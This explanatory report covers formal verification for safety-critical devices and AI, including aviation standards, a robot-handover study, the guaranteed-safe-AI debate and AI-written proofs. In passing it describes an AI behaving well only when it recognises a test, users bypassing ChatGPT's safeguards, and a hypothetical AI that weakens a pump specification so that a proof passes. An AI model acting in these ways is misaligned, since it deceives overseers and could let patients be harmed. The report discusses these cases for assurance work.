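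Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have run. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 instead requires engineers to justify every assumption, show that the requirements specify an output for every input, look for unintended links between inputs and outputs, and search for code that no requirement calls for. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot find every missing requirement. They report that proof took Airbus less effort overall than testing individual functions, particularly because engineers could repeat it easily after changes. Their co-authors come from Airbus and other organisations that use or develop formal verification tools, so they have an interest in the method's success.

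For industrial equipment, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends formal proof of software at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. A maker who omits a highly recommended technique is expected to explain why. At SIL 2, the level assumed for the packing arm's stop function, a proof would help the maker's case, but other methods can be enough.

The rules for learned components are less settled. In the 2023 study *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates how long a bearing will last. They checked whether the estimate stayed stable under small input changes and whether the network behaved as intended. The estimate guides maintenance on the ground, so an error is less immediately dangerous than a wrong steering command. EASA concluded that formal methods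 could help meet several of its certification objectives, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. It did not recommend a particular method.

An aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is also in preparation. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only networks trained on labelled data and frozen before use. It also excludes functions at aviation's two most critical assurance levels, A and B. The standards bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) still describes it as a draft. The working group has discussed using formal methods in the standard, but even a complete proof about a network would not make the first edition apply to the excluded functions.

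The FDA and EU requirements for medical devices described earlier do not include a formal proof. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommends an assurance case, and a maker could include a proof as evidence in it. But medicine has no counterpart to DO-333 that states which tests a proof can replace. A pump maker may therefore have to pay for both the proof and the tests, which makes proofs less attractive even where they would be useful.

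### A robot that hands over objects

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking, simulation and physical experiment to one task, so that each method can expose mistakes in the others. In the task, a humanoid robot called BERT 2 picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. It should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The team set a target of 95% successful handovers for factory use and 60% for research.

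They began with a model of about 300 lines of code. They had no data on the sensors, so they assumed each was right 95% of the time. They also assumed the person always cooperated. The model checker calculated a success rate of almost 100%, because the modelled robot could keep taking readings until all three sensors agreed or time ran out.

In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The robot sometimes dropped the leg before the person could take it, which could not happen in the model. The team also rewrote the program that checked the simulated runs, which had a similar gap because it began checking only after the sensors had approved the handover. The simulator also overstated how often the robot dropped the leg. When the team had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, the robot dropped it 3 times, not 20.

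Ten volunteers then took the leg from the real robot ten times each, and 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and misjudged the position of the hand three times. The team made the simulated physics more realistic, added errors in tracking the leg, and let the simulated person pull more gently. The simulated success rate rose to 87.8% over 500 runs. In one run, the robot's control software crashed because its motion-planning program did not respond in time. Neither the original model nor the volunteers' trials had revealed this fault.

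When the team put the measured sensor errors into the formal model, it still gave almost 100%. The measured rates applied to a whole handover, but the model applied them to each reading and let the robot try again. Allowing one result per sensor lowered the success rate to 90.0%. Adding dropped objects and the software crash brought it to 88.0%:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The four factors are the chances that the robot detects the pull, locates the hand, keeps its grip and avoids the crash.

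The team had tuned the model and the simulator to the experiment, so the agreement among the three final figures is not independent confirmation. With 100 handovers, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 94%, and eight of the ten volunteers were robotics students or professionals. Even so, the result counts against the 95% target. The earlier disagreements were more informative than the final agreement because each one helped the team find a specific mistake.

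The team did not tune the methods to agree on the other safety requirements, four of which appear below.

| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hold if the person is not ready | Always true | Met in 53 of 53 tests | Never tested |
| Let go if the person is ready | True with 88.0% probability | Met in 446 of 446 | Met in 88 of 98 |
| Start at restricted speed | Not in the model | Met in 437 of 500 | Met in 78 of 98 |
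| Move slowly within 10 cm of the person | Not in the model | Never tested | Met in 90 of 90 |

The simulation had a perfect score for letting go because "ready" was defined as whatever the sensors reported, so a sensor error could not count as a failure. In the experiment, the team judged readiness by watching the person.

The proof in the first row is also weaker than it appears, because the model assumes that the person always looks, holds and pulls correctly and that the sensors never report readiness by mistake. The proof therefore provides almost no evidence of safety when a person looks away while the robot is deciding whether to let go. Engineers can catch such empty proofs by using the model checker to test whether the dangerous situation can occur in the model.

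### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Webster and colleagues treat proof as one source of evidence among several. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to rely on it much more for safety claims. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes that highly capable or safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. Vancomycert is a small example, with a world model that represents the body as a single tank and a specification that limits the drug's concentration.

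Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot give strong enough guarantees because their results apply only to conditions similar to those tested. An attacker may find a dangerous input that the testers missed, and an AI system that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proofs, since bridge engineers use approximate models and safety margins, and still inspect the finished bridge.

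The main objection to formal methods is that nobody can model bodies, hospitals and homes well enough for a proof to guarantee what happens in them. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple bacterial cell, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complex cells. Even a perfect model of the body would need measurements of the particular patient. Engineers formally checked the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely.

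*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because developers must now show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend that effort analysing threats directly, though he still wants formal methods used alongside other assurance tools.

Supporters reply that engineers rarely need to simulate every cell or atom, because they can use simpler models with conservative margins and design systems to be easy to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept probabilistic bounds and want world models to be conservative, so their proposal does not demand certainty. This reply works well for the hospital cart, whose safety depends mostly on distance, speed and braking. It is weaker for the painkiller pump because, although engineers can prove a limit on how much drug the pump delivers,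 the drug's effect on a patient's breathing also depends on sleep, illness and other medicines.

Statistics show how much a proof can contribute in such cases. If a dosing proof is correct for every patient who fits the model, then

chance of an unsafe dose ≤ chance that the patient does not fit the model

By the rule of three, researchers would need about 3,000 patients who all fit the model to show with 95% confidence that it fits all but 1 patient in 1,000. The researchers still need data, but the proof changes what they have to measure. They can compare blood samples with the model's predictions without waiting for anyone to be overdosed, which can be a real advantage.

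Later contributions have not settled the dispute. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Robin Young argues that correct behaviour is fundamentally hard to specify, partly because even simplified forms of the checking problem are NP-complete. That result alone is not decisive, because verifying standard neural networks is also NP-complete, yet tools solve many practical cases.

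In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls for a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. He compares this to the rules for selling drugs. But drug regulators get their numbers from trials, so the comparison supports a numerical standard without showing that the numbers must come from proofs. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the US aviation regulator, takes a broader approach, recommending new standards for AI and more research on real-time monitoring and how people work with AI.

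### What changes when AI writes the proofs

In 2024, some supporters of guaranteed safety expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. That forecast has held up, and AI systems now write long proofs that proof assistants check step by step. Engineers can use such a proof even if they don't trust the AI, because the proof assistant applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Someone still has to read the statement about the pump's volume limit, but not the 50,000 lines that prove it.

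Collins Aerospace (2026) describes a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, that combines generative AI with formal methods. The aim is to find out whether ordinary product engineers could build and maintain verified systems this way. The company lists two familiar barriers: verification tools work poorly on real systems, and their interfaces are designed for experts. AI could help most with the second, by writing proofs and explaining why they fail.

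Faster proofs shorten only part of the verification work. Suppose verifying the pump takes 100 days, with 20 spent on the specification, 30 on checking the model against the pump and 50 on the proofs. If AI cuts the time for proofs by 95%, the project still takes 52.5 days. The savings may be greater after updates, when the specification often stays the same and engineers mainly need to repeat the proofs. Faster proofs would not help with requirements that engineers cannot express in a model, which make up 77 of the 97 requirements for the FDA's reference pump.

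AI can also introduce a new error if it writes the specification as well as the proof. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that the pump never delivers more than 2 millilitres in an hour, and the AI adds the condition "provided that nobody restarts it". The proof assistant would accept a valid proof of this weaker statement, and a patient could still receive 4 millilitres. Engineers can reduce this risk by settling the specification before the AI starts and having the tool list every assumption.

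A second AI could review the specification, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Tan cites Elliot Kim and colleagues, who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, including models from different companies. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers.

Tan proposes deciding for each piece of engineering work whether AI should take part and what would justify accepting the result. The table applies the framework's six arrangements to the learned pump.

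| Arrangement | Possible use for the pump |
|---|---|
| AI produces the work and a fixed check accepts or rejects it | Proofs of the volume limit |
| AI produces the work and a statistical test sets when to accept it | Sorting thousands of routine alarm records |
| AI produces a draft and an authorised person decides whether to accept it | Turning a written requirement into logic |
| AI gives advice and an authorised person does the work | Looking for missing hazards |
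| An established tool does the work without AI | Calculating drug concentrations |
| AI takes no part | Deciding how much overdose risk is acceptable |

Tan also separates two questions that people can confuse when a proof succeeds: whether the checker is right about the formal statement, and whether that statement captures what people wanted. Approving a formal specification records who accepted it, but does not prove that it matches the original requirement. If no fixed check or reliable statistical test exists, the work has to go to a person or stay with an established method.

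Tan tried the framework on a 17-task structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI wrote a program that generated the part's shape, and it passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked acceptable. But the software calculates stress by dividing the part into small pieces, and there was not enough evidence that the results would stay the same with smaller pieces. The framework therefore referred the question to an engineer instead of passing the analysis automatically.

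This shows how a rule fixed in advance can prevent a favourable number from being accepted as sufficient evidence. It is a limited trial of the AI checks, because they were applied to only one AI-written program, which passed, so it is still unknown whether they would catch a bad one. Tan does not claim that the wing part is safe or that the method saves time. A pump maker could test its checks by planting known errors in AI-written specifications and counting how many are caught, much as a hospital can measure how many dangerous doses its nurses catch.
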